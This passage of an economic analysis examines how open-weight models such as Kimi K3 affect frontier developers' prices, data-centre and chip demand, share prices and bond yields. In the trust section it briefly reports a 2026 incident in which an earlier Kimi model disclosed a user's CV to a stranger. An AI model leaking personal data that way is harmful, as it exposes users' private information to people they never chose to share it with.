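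Customers can sometimes get around this protection by keeping the tool and replacing the model. Dubach did this when he ran Kimi K3 inside Claude Code. Cursor, which competes with Claude Code, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic earns most of its money from model use, so a popular tool is worth much less to it when the tool runs someone else's model.

A frontier developer with large data-centre contracts can take on customers that a smaller rival has to turn away. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once a model's weights are public, however, other companies can supply the missing capacity. Fireworks, an American hosting firm, sells K3 from servers in the United States and promises not to keep customers' data. Capacity also costs the leaders money, as Anthropic's short-term computing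 bill shows.

**Switching costs.** A company that changes models has to rewrite prompts, reconnect its software, reset permissions and repeat its tests. Individual users lose their chat history and whatever the assistant has learned about them. Taboga cites the premium customers paid for closed models in 2025 as evidence of these costs. He concedes that customers can overcome them, as shown by the later fall in closed models' share of OpenRouter traffic and by switches such as Lindy's.

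Few of Anthropic's customers are bound to stay for long. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue in the third quarter alone. Alphabet's contracted revenue is about 40 times as large. Long contracts therefore protect the cloud companies much more than they protect Anthropic, which has itself promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

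Going public would put Anthropic under pressure to make its revenue predictable, and it could respond by asking customers for longer commitments. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that this pressure will affect how Anthropic prices and packages its products, at a time when buyers want lower costs.

**Trust.** Banks, hospitals and public agencies need a supplier they can audit and hold liable, which they don't get by downloading a model. Many also worry about Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence. Taboga cites a 2026 incident in which an earlier Kimi model disclosed a user's CV to a stranger.

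An American hosting firm can ease some of these worries by offering the contract and keeping the data in the country, but it can't show that the model itself is safe. Customers can also lose trust in closed developers. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the American government restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that Anthropic suspended access for every customer until the restrictions ended. A company running downloaded weights on its own servers would have been unaffected. Spellbook distrusted its supplier because the supplier had become its competitor.

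**Private data.** Every conversation shows a developer what users asked, what they corrected and whether they were satisfied, and new rivals can't buy that record. Google also has its web index and YouTube, and xAI has the posts on X. How long this advantage lasts depends partly on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic warned investors that such copying could let competitors sell similar products at lower cost. The advantage also depends on customers' willingness to share data, and data sharing was the subject of one of the complaints Anthropic tried to answer in September.

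These protections are strongest for large, regulated customers and weakest for software companies with their own engineers, which often buy the most tokens. They also do not always belong to the company that makes the model. Google has its own chips, data centres and customers, so it could lose profit on Gemini and recover it elsewhere, while Anthropic has fewer ways to do that.

### Faster releases, lower prices and free models

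A frontier developer can respond to an open-weight rival by releasing a better model sooner. A few days after K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Some commentators suspect that American developers hold back finished models for such moments, though Taboga found no public evidence of this.

Rapid releases are expensive because each new model shortens the time its predecessor has to earn back its cost. A high score doesn't guarantee sales, either. Mowshowitz listed Opus 5 among the unpopular versions, and Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the quarter of the model's release. He interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI speed up its own research, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if this fails.

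Developers can also offer a range of models at different prices, so that a cheap rival competes with only one of them. Even if extra use makes up for the revenue lost to a price cut, as Demirer and colleagues estimated, profit falls because the extra tokens cost money to produce. Suppose a million Opus tokens cost $8 to produce. At $25 per million, a customer buys 100 million tokens for $2,500, and Anthropic keeps $1,700 after running costs. At $20, the customer buys 125 million tokens and still pays $2,500, but Anthropic keeps only $1,500. To keep $1,700, it would also have to cut the running cost by a fifth, to $6.40 per million.

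American companies have also published open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron. Giving models away works best for a company that also sells something their users need. Nvidia sells chips whichever model wins, and Google rents out computing power. OpenAI has less to sell alongside a free model, and it has kept its best models closed. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only through its own apps and a paid service.

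Developers can also sell finished products instead of tokens, as Anthropic did with its legal product. Products are harder to compare on price, but selling them can drive away the application companies that buy the model, as happened with Spellbook.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model with three companies and two periods to work out when these responses make sense. An established developer sets a fee and decides how open to be. A deployer, such as a company that builds a coding tool, adapts the developer's model for its users. In the second period, a new developer offers a rival model, and the deployer chooses between the two.

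Openness here covers published documentation and tools as well as downloadable weights. It helps the deployer adapt the first model, which increases use, but it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt later. However, as the deployer uses the first model more, it learns how that model behaves, which makes staying with it easier. The developer's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is.

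| Strategy | When it pays | Fee | Openness | After the rival arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Learning is weak | High | Full | The deployer leaves |
| Defend | Learning is stronger | High | Restricted | The deployer stays |
| Dominate | Learning is very strong | Low at first | Greater, but still partial | The deployer stays |

A developer that chooses Harvest expects to lose the customer, so it earns what it can before then and gains nothing from secrecy. A developer that chooses Dominate gives up revenue now by charging a low fee, which encourages customers to use its product, gain experience with it, and pay later.

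Anthropic's approach to Fable looks most like Defend, because it charges a high fee and keeps the weights closed. Its price cuts to Opus and Sonnet could be a step towards Dominate if they are meant to keep customers, but falling running costs could also explain them. Meta's change from open to closed models loosely fits the prediction that developers become less open when they start to defend their customers. The match is imperfect because Harvest requires a high fee, and Meta let people download Llama for free.

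Xu and colleagues find that developers have a harder time keeping deployers who can take their experience with them to a new model, which could make it harder to keep prices high. Taboga counts connections built on the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for linking models to other software, as a switching cost. But because the standard is shared, a company can reuse some of those connections with a different model. As such work becomes more portable, charging low prices now does less to keep customers later.

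Xu and colleagues assume that the quality of the first developer's model stays the same, so they leave out the race between closed developers that probably mattered most to Anthropic in the third quarter. Xu and colleagues explain what a developer might do about one customer and one rival, but they don't estimate how high prices will be.

### Government limits on Chinese models

Governments could protect closed developers by keeping Chinese models out, but the bans so far are narrow. Australia prohibited DeepSeek's products on federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction for its state administration that July. Neither ban stops private companies from using the models.

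U.S. senators introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. It would bar federal agencies, with some exceptions, from buying or using AI from companies in countries the government classes as foreign adversaries. It would not cover private use, and Congress had not passed it by August 2026. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted the transfer of certain sensitive data to companies in China or with certain ties to it. The rule can affect a business that sends customer records to a Chinese developer's own service, but it matters much less if the business runs the same model on American servers, because no data goes to China.

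On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the House of Representatives called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), an article about their report in The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as users, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models. Barring the models from government work could lead some contractors to drop them altogether.

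Much of the industry opposes broad restrictions. On 24 July, Nvidia and many other companies, including most American AI developers, published an open letter arguing that open weights strengthen competition, let customers adapt models and help them avoid dependence on one supplier. Some signatories have a direct interest, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and cloud companies can charge for hosting it. Support from closed developers is more surprising, though several of them also publish open-weight models.

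Even if the United States completely banned Chinese open-weight models, American ones would still cap prices. The cap would apply later, because the best American open-weight model is nearly three months further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one. For the hypothetical developer that gains $240 million from each extra month without a rival, that delay would be worth about $700 million per model. A ban would not affect customers in other countries or stop OpenAI or xAI from undercutting Anthropic.

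## Does cheaper AI reduce the need for data centres?

Open-weight models run on the same kinds of chips as closed ones. If a company stops buying Claude from Anthropic and starts buying GLM-5.2 from an American hosting firm, Anthropic loses the revenue, but the hosting firm still needs servers to run the model. Data-centre owners as a group lose only if the world needs less computing than they built for, or if computing rents for less. Both depend on how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper, and on why it got cheaper.

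### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. The engines needed less coal for the same work, which made steam power cheaper, and people found enough new uses for it to outweigh the savings. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) lists two conditions for this effect, a gain in efficiency and elastic demand.

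Demand is elastic when use grows by a larger proportion than the price falls. If the price elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price *p*, and *K* stands for the size of the market, then

use = *K* × *p*^(−*e*)

spending = *p* × use = *K* × *p*^(1 − *e*)

A lower price therefore raises total spending only if *e* is greater than 1. If *e* is 1.3, a 90 percent price cut multiplies spending by 0.1^(−0.3), or about 2.

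| *e* | Use after a 90% price cut | Spending after a 90% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | Down 68% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as much | Down 37% |
| 1.0 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | Doubled |

In every row people use far more AI than before, so rising token counts alone can't show that the industry is earning more.

### Estimates of *e* for AI

Four studies have estimated *e* from OpenRouter's data. The study by Demirer and colleagues and *State of AI* date from around the end of 2025. The newer two are *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects three earlier estimates for ordinary cloud computing.

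| Source | What it compares | *e* |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | The same model at different hosts, day by day | Just above 1 |
| Lisk | Groups of similar models from one developer, week by week | 0.78 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Model versions with different prices | About 0.7 |
| *State of AI* | Different models at different prices | 0.05–0.07 |
| *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* | Amazon's cloud in 2013 | 1.2 |
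| *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* | Later studies of cloud computing | 0.5, and 0.63–0.94 |

Most of these estimates are below 1, but none of them measures what matters for data centres, which is how total use responds when AI as a whole gets cheaper. If one host cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other hosts. An estimate for a single model or host includes this switching, so it overstates the response of the whole market. For that reason, Demirer and colleagues doubt that the Jevons paradox operates across the market in the short run, even though their own estimate is above 1.

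OpenAI's discounts show how much users can switch between models. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, and left Sol at its list price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol. *There's not enough AI*, by the venture investor Tunguz, discusses an 80 percent OpenAI price cut. If both discounts were that size, *e* was about 1.1 for Terra and 1.6 for Luna. But most of the discounted models' gain in share came from other developers, so these figures are weak evidence about total use.

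Other errors go the opposite way, making customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Customers need time to build new products around a cheaper model, and weekly data miss most of the use this adds. Zhang and colleagues also warn that expensive versions may have advantages they could not measure. Lisk's figure depends heavily on his assumption that the whole market is twice the use he observes. If it is one and a half times, *e* rises from 0.78 to 1.10.

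Spending on OpenRouter rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November 2026, while the average price of a token fell 84 percent. If lower prices alone had caused the rise in spending, *e* would be about 2.2. That estimate is far too high, because models also improved, new customers arrived, and about half of the price fall came from agents resending cached text. In *Jevons or Bust*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz looked at similar data and asked whether lower prices were driving paid demand. It answered, "seems like it, but it’s a little hard to tell".

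Researchers who need a price elasticity of demand for their models assume one. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) uses 2 for AI inference, and *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses 0.2 to 0.7, on the grounds that computing is a small part of what AI services are worth. If prices fell by 90 percent, spending would rise tenfold under the first assumption and fall by 50 to 84 percent under the second.

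### Two kinds of price cut

Spending on AI can fall without reducing demand for chips. Suppose the closed model from the earlier example, which costs $3 per million tokens to run and sells for $15, drops in price to $5. The seller may have accepted a thinner margin while each million tokens still costs $3 to produce, or engineers may have found a way to run the model with a third of the computing, which cuts the cost to $1. Customers pay the same price and use the same number of tokens in both cases, but the second case needs only about a third as many chips.

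| *e* | Tokens used | Chip time if margins shrink | Chip time if each token needs a third of the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times | Down 42% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 2.4 times | Down 20% |
| 1.3 | 4.2 times | 4.2 times | Up 39% |

If AI gets cheaper because margins shrink, demand for chips rises whatever the value of *e*. With *e* at 0.8, the developer's profit after running costs falls by 60 percent, but the data-centre owner rents out 2.4 times as many chips. This is the strongest argument against Wood's conclusion that cheap models make data centres worthless. If AI gets cheaper because each token needs less computing, demand for chips falls unless *e* is above 1, and the estimates above don't settle whether it is.

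Some price cuts reflect lower running costs, and others reflect thinner margins. The MIT researchers who measured falling prices attributed most of the decline to lower running costs, which can reduce chip demand. Tunguz wondered whether OpenAI's 80 percent price cut came from a cost breakthrough or was an attempt to gain market share. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes engineering work that cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent and experiments that raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent. Those two gains alone would explain much less than an 80 percent cut, so thinner margins may account for part of it.

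The two best-known Chinese releases also differ in how much computing they need. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at each step, according to Taboga, so it needed unusually little computing. Kimi K3 is about four times as large as R1 and uses more tokens than most models. A customer who moves from a closed model to K3 may need at least as much chip time as before.

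Cheaper tokens can also lead customers to use more of them on each task. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that demand for computing has no natural limit as long as more computing gives better answers, and that developers would put even a thousandfold gain in software efficiency into deeper reasoning. That is too strong, since customers' budgets are limited and spending on OpenRouter has lagged behind token use since October. But it fits the past two years fairly well, when the cost of running the best model on a test rose while the cost of reaching a given score fell sharply.

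### Chip demand since DeepSeek R1

R1 was the first big test of whether efficient models reduce the need for chips. Investors feared they would, and Nvidia's shares fell sharply in January 2025, but its sales then rose. Taboga compares sales in the quarter to April 2025 with those in the same quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's own results extend the record to October.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue, in billions of dollars |
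|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44 |
| October 2025 | 57.0 |
| April 2026 | 82 |
| July 2026 | 96.2 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 |
| January 2027 (Nvidia's forecast) | About 130 |

Nvidia's revenue forecast covers an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing. Without that week, the forecast is about $121 billion, only 4 percent more than the quarter before, compared with growth of 20 percent in the quarter to October. But Nvidia is still planning for rapid growth. It expects revenue to grow by about 75 percent in the financial year that starts in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026), and its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a quarter.

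This record rules out the simplest fear, that a cheap and efficient model would quickly make customers need fewer chips, but it doesn't show that the chips will pay for themselves. Nvidia's revenue measures what data-centre owners buy, and an over-investment boom of the kind Wood describes would also produce record chip sales until it ended. Hyperscalers' spending, which is due to rise by more than three-quarters in 2026, has the same weakness as evidence. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) adds a further reason for caution. It mentions an accounting investigation of Nvidia by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, but not what the investigation concerns.

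Rental prices are better evidence, because a glut of computing would push them down. In mid-October 2026 Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An H100 draws about 700 watts. If cooling adds 50% and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering the chip costs about 16 cents an hour. The H100 is therefore far from the end of its economic life, which is evidence against Michael Burry's claim that AI chips last two to three years. Whether owners will recover their costs also depends on what they paid and how often the chips are rented.

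By 28 November the implied rental price of the newer B200 was $9.52 an hour and that of the B300 was $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Because these prices are implied, they are not comparable with the October transactions. Over the week, prices rose for the B200 and the older H100 and H200, but fell for the B300. Neither these prices nor Anthropic's purchase of expensive short-term computing in the third quarter suggests a glut.

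Cloud companies also have large backlogs of orders. The future revenue in Alphabet's signed contracts equals more than four years of Google Cloud's sales at the current rate. But some of the clouds' future revenue depends on AI developers, which are among their biggest customers. Anthropic's spending commitments, mostly for computing, equal about eleven years of its revenue at October's pace. If cheap models stopped Anthropic from growing, some of the revenue cloud companies expect would be in doubt.

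Wood himself applies the Jevons paradox to part of the industry. In the June note in which he first blamed Chinese models, he wrote that falling token prices "should lead to rising DRAM prices" (DRAM is the main type of memory chip). Jefferies also added memory makers to its recommended portfolios. According to The Tribune, he saw "zero sign of AI capex slowing". His position is consistent if use keeps rising and the companies selling components profit from it, while the companies buying them do not.

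### Small models and companies' own servers

In September 2026 Jefferies argued that large data centres could be left short of work even if total AI use does not fall, because small models are improving quickly and companies could run them on their own machines. The report set this risk against forecasts that the four largest spenders would lay out up to $990 billion in 2027. 李 summarises the report in Chinese in *小模型本地部署“抢走”云端算力需求，万亿美元数据中心资本开支面临考验*.

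Jefferies' main evidence was a "congestion index" from Swerve Research Technologies, which tracks how long requests wait for Anthropic's servers. In September the index implied that server use was 26 percent below its January and February peak.

A queue gets shorter when demand falls, but also when the company adds servers or runs its software more efficiently. Anthropic's computing costs nearly tripled between the first quarter and the third, and its revenue more than tripled, so it was serving far more customers in September than in January. When servers are nearly full, small changes in how busy they are also cause large changes in waiting time. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the servers are busy. If that share falls from 95 to 93.4 percent, the wait falls by 26 percent. 李 also notes that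 the index does not translate directly into revenue.

Jefferies' second sign of spare capacity was that Meta had reportedly held talks in July about renting up to $10 billion of data-centre capacity to Anthropic over two years. This suggests that Meta had more capacity than it needed at the time and Anthropic had too little, so a deal would have put the spare capacity to use. A sign of a general glut would be an owner unable to rent out capacity at a price that covers its costs.

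The argument about small models rests on *Intelligence per Watt*, a study by Stanford University and the hosting firm Together AI. According to 李, the study found that small models were quickly catching up with large ones while using 50 to 85 percent less energy and computing. If every task moved to such a model, use would have to grow to between two and almost seven times its current level to keep demand for computing the same. OpenRouter's token count rose about 46-fold in the year to late November, though much of that was cached text, which takes little computing to process.

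Running a model on one's own servers is also expensive unless they are busy. The $30-an-hour server from the earlier example costs the same when nobody is using it. At full use it produces a million tokens for $3, but a company that uses it a tenth of the time pays $30 for the same number. To match a host that charges $5, the company must keep the server busy 60 percent of the time. Hosts keep their servers busy by pooling customers who need them at different hours. Banks and others with strict rules on data may accept the extra cost, but they were already keeping some AI in-house.

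There is little evidence that companies are moving AI work out of the public cloud in large numbers. In June, Jefferies quoted a claim of "a massive acceleration" in such moves, but The Tribune describes the source only as AI feedback that the broker had received. Nvidia's sales are a rough check. In the quarter to October, its sales to hyperscalers rose about 70 percent from a year earlier to $60.1 billion, while sales to other data-centre customers almost tripled to $47.5 billion. Some computing may therefore be shifting away from hyperscalers, but the second group includes neoclouds as well as companies buying their own servers. Sales of chips for use outside data centres grew by 42 percent to $8.2 billion, much more slowly than data-centre sales. That is some evidence against AI moving onto laptops and office machines, though Nvidia's figures leave out devices that run on other companies'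 chips.

If companies moved their AI work to their own servers, cloud companies would lose business but chipmakers would not. Chip sales might even rise, because a company that buys enough servers for its busiest hour leaves many of them idle the rest of the day.

### What hyperscalers earn from open-weight models

Amazon, Microsoft and Google can host open-weight models. They also sell some closed models on behalf of the developers, and rent computing power to those developers. Demirer and colleagues found that a closed model costs almost the same wherever customers buy it, because resale contracts usually fix the price. Hosts of open-weight models set their own prices and change them often. Weighted by use, 10.5 percent of open-weight prices changed in a given week, compared with 0.9 percent of closed ones. The number of companies selling access to models rose from 27 to 90 during 2025,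 and some open-weight models had more than 20 hosts.

A hyperscaler therefore keeps the whole price of an open-weight token but can't charge much for it, while it shares the much higher price of a closed token with the developer. Suppose a server can run either kind of model and produces 10 million tokens an hour. The closed model sells for $15 per million tokens, of which the hyperscaler passes $10 to the developer and keeps $5. The open model sells for $3.50, all of which the hyperscaler keeps. The hyperscaler is left with $50 an hour from the closed model and $35 from the open one. These figures are invented, since Alphabet, for example, reports Google Cloud's revenue as a whole.

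Hosting the open model benefits the hyperscaler if it has idle servers, which would otherwise earn nothing and can now earn $35 an hour. If all its servers are in use, each one that moves from the closed model to the open one costs the company $15 an hour.

Lower prices would also increase use. With *e* at 0.8, the drop from $15 to $3.50 raises use 3.2-fold, so the work that kept one server busy now needs 3.2 servers, which together earn $112 an hour. The hyperscaler's revenue more than doubles, but each server earns 30 percent less. An owner who bought servers expecting each to earn $50 an hour could lose money on them even if they ran at full capacity.

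Lisk found very little switching between open and closed models up to February 2026. When one model's price changed, use shifted about 15 times as strongly between models of the same kind as between open and closed models. This suggests that most open-weight use at the time added to closed use instead of replacing it, which is the best case for data-centre owners. His data end just before open-weight models' share of OpenRouter began to climb, so customers may switch more readily now.

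Nvidia earns money from both closed and open-weight models. In November it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers download open weights. Hyperscalers are less neutral, because they own shares in the closed developers. According to Taboga, Amazon holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. A customer who moves from Claude to an open-weight model on Amazon's cloud still pays Amazon for computing, but reduces the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

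## Who loses, in investors' eyes, when a strong open-weight model appears?

Share prices respond to a new open-weight model within days, so price changes around a release give a rough idea of who investors think will lose.

### What an event window can show

Economists measure such reactions over an event window, a short period that begins before investors know the news and ends once they have had time to respond. If nothing else important happens in that period, the change in a company's share price is an estimate of what the news was worth to its shareholders. Researchers often subtract the change they would expect from movements in the whole market and call the remainder the abnormal return.

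The length of the window is a compromise between catching delayed reactions and excluding unrelated news. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after usage figures and outside analyses had circulated, so a two-day window around the release would have missed the reaction. A window of several weeks would have included unrelated news, though averaging over many releases helps because such news tends to cancel out.

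Price changes in an event window reflect only what surprised investors. If investors already expect a strong model, its release may not move prices, even if the model later takes many customers.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga compared the reactions to R1 and to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. The table shows the percentage change from the market close on the first day of each window to the close on the last, so the January window covers one trading day and the July window covers two.

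| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | –1.5 | –1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 | –3.0 | –3.1 |
| World share index | –0.9 | –1.7 |
| American semiconductor index (SOX) | –9.1 | –5.8 |
| Nvidia | –17.0 | –4.6 |
| Alphabet | –4.2 | –6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | –5.2 |
| Amazon | +0.2 | –3.0 |
| Microsoft | –2.1 | –0.5 |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | –5.0 |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | –1.8 |
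| Zhipu | No data | –35.1 |
| MiniMax | No data | –17.1 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | –0.7 |
| Tencent | +1.4 | –1.3 |
| Xiaomi | +0.7 | +3.9 |

The two main American indexes fell by almost the same amount in January 2025 and July 2026, but different companies took the largest losses. In January 2025 they were companies that supply computing. Nvidia lost a record $589 billion of market value in a day, according to a press report that Björkegren cites. In July 2026 the worst-hit companies in the table were Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, and its rival MiniMax. Nvidia fell 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100 in January 2025, but only 1.5 points more in July 2026. This comparison is crude, since Nvidia is itself a large part of the index.

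Taboga thinks investors learned different things from DeepSeek's model and Moonshot's K3. DeepSeek's low reported training cost and low prices suggested that AI might need far less computing than analysts had assumed, so investors sold chip shares. Moonshot made no such claim and charged prices close to those of the leading American developers. On his reading, investors learned from K3 that there was one more credible supplier at an existing price, which mattered most to companies that sold similar models and little else. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 overtook it. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, but their shares barely fell or even rose, because they have other businesses that can earn money from AI.

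Goldman Sachs similarly attributed the falls in Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices to investors' worries about unstable prices and about how long any Chinese developer could stay ahead, according to The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment* (2026). K3 cost more than twice as much per token as Zhipu's GLM-5.2, so Zhipu's shareholders were probably reacting to a better model rather than a cheaper one.

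The change in the hyperscalers' share prices between the two windows in the table fits Wood's argument better. The four companies fell by about 1 percent on average in January 2025, less than the Nasdaq 100, and by 3.8 percent in July 2026, slightly more than the index. If AI needs fewer chips, companies that buy chips can save money, which may be why Meta's shares rose after R1. Another strong model supplier doesn't give them that saving and may reduce what they can charge for their own models. Alphabet and Meta, which both sell closed models, fell the most of the four in July 2026. However, both windows were in earnings seasons, when investors also had company results to react to.

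Some investors gained. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reports that shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 5.4 percent on the Monday after K3's release because investors expected competition between developers to increase spending on chips. 凤凰网's *中国开源大模型Kimi K3，干崩了美股半导体* (2026) reports that shares in Jiuan Medical, a Chinese company that owns roughly 4 percent of Moonshot, rose by the maximum the exchange allows on four of five trading days. K3 was not the only reason to buy Jiuan's shares, because the company had also just forecast that its half-year profit would at least triple, largely because of its technology investments.

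### How much of the fall was due to the models?

Taboga treats the figures as descriptive and does not try to separate the effect of either model from other news. The July window is especially hard to interpret because the war between the United States and Iran escalated again and investors were already selling chip shares. The chip index lost about 10 percent over the whole week, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. If this is the index in Taboga's table, chip shares had lost more than 4 percent that week before his window began.

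Investors also had other reasons to be nervous. In Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Steve Hou of the research firm Silicon Data mentioned long-standing worries about capital expenditure and circular financing. Shares in the chip manufacturer TSMC fell 7 percent on 17 July, although the company had just reported a 77 percent rise in quarterly operating profit (Fortune, 2026).

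Zhipu's shares were already volatile before K3. By 12 June they had fallen 44.9 percent from their peak, and MiniMax's had fallen 52.9 percent, according to FT中文网's *From scarcity to execution*. Ten days later, Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 40 percent, valuing the company at HK$1 trillion. Fortune (2026) later put its revenue for the previous year at only $106 million. On 8 July, early investors also became free to sell 25.7 million Zhipu shares they had agreed to hold until then. Bad news could easily cause a very large fall in such a share, so the 35.1 percent fall probably exaggerates the damage investors expected K3 to do to Zhipu's business.

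The evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic is even weaker. Neither company had sold shares to the public by July, so Taboga used thinly traded futures contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges. ChinaTechNews quotes Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the broker IG, as saying that K3 had cut estimates of the two companies' combined value by $314 billion. Even if each company had been worth $2 trillion, the falls in Taboga's table would come to only $136 billion. Neither estimate is reliable enough to establish how much value the companies lost.

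Two releases are also a very small sample, and Taboga chose them because they came with large falls. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, shocked markets less than its predecessor had, according to Fortune. Leaving out quiet releases makes open-weight models look more dangerous to shareholders than they usually are.

### Did the losses last?

Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent after R1 was released. InternetUA reports that American technology shares recovered soon afterwards, once OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had announced multibillion-dollar investments. When Moonshot released K3 eighteen months after R1, Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world. Investors who sold because they expected R1 to reduce demand for chips were wrong, at least over that period.

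The July losses are harder to trace. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, American share indexes were lower than they had been just after K3's release. But the sell-off that followed the midterm elections had other causes, so the lower indexes are not evidence that K3 was to blame.

### Government bonds and 47 model releases

Studies of many releases avoid some of these problems. The best-known studies use American government bonds instead of shares. A share price can change because investors expect different profits or because they value future money differently. A government bond makes fixed payments, so its price mostly reflects how investors value future money. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it is repaid, and it falls when the price rises. Investors measure changes in yield in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage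 point.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term yields fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the July 2026 version, they studied 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, all for closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities. To check whether chance could explain this, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 random draws of dates from the same years. The result passed this test for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, even after they corrected for testing many bonds, but not for a 30-day window.

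The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models had open weights, the pattern was similar but weaker.

Björkegren extended the original study by separating open-weight from closed models. He collected 47 releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed, and measured yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. The median yield on long-term bonds fell by about 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by about 10 around open-weight ones. Across all releases, the net change was roughly zero.

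Many of the windows overlapped, so the same day could fall ten days after one release and three days before another. Björkegren therefore also ran a regression that estimated a separate effect for each day in the window and added up the effects of overlapping releases. The table shows the total change by the fifteenth day after a release, in basis points.

| Government bond | Closed releases | Open-weight releases | Gap |
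|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | –9.8 | –4.5 | 5.3 |
| 10 years | –19.5 | +12.8 | 32.3 |
| 30 years | –17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |

The gap between open-weight and closed releases could easily be chance for the one-year bond. For the longer bonds, it is strong and held in most of Björkegren's checks. The rise in yields around open-weight releases, taken alone, is less certain, because in several checks he could not clearly distinguish it from the general trend.

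Yields moved much the same way around the nine Chinese open-weight releases, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, as around the other 14, from Meta, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. With groups this small, the study could have missed a real difference. The models' test scores and distance from the frontier did not explain the pattern either.

### Why would yields move in opposite directions?

One of Björkegren's explanations is that open-weight models allow many more companies to build AI systems, and interest rates rise if those companies borrow to do so. Large technology companies, by contrast, could pay for closed AI largely from their own cash. This explanation implies that open-weight models increase investment, which is nearly the opposite of Wood's forecast.

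Other explanations depend on how investors think AI will change the economy. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or fear that AI could end civilisation, and less saving raises yields. On this reasoning, open-weight releases made extreme outcomes seem more likely and closed releases made them seem less likely. But the implied effects are so large that they are hard to believe. Using a simple economic model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the 30 releases they studied would have lowered expected consumption growth by 1.47 percentage points a year, which is partly why they consider other explanations.

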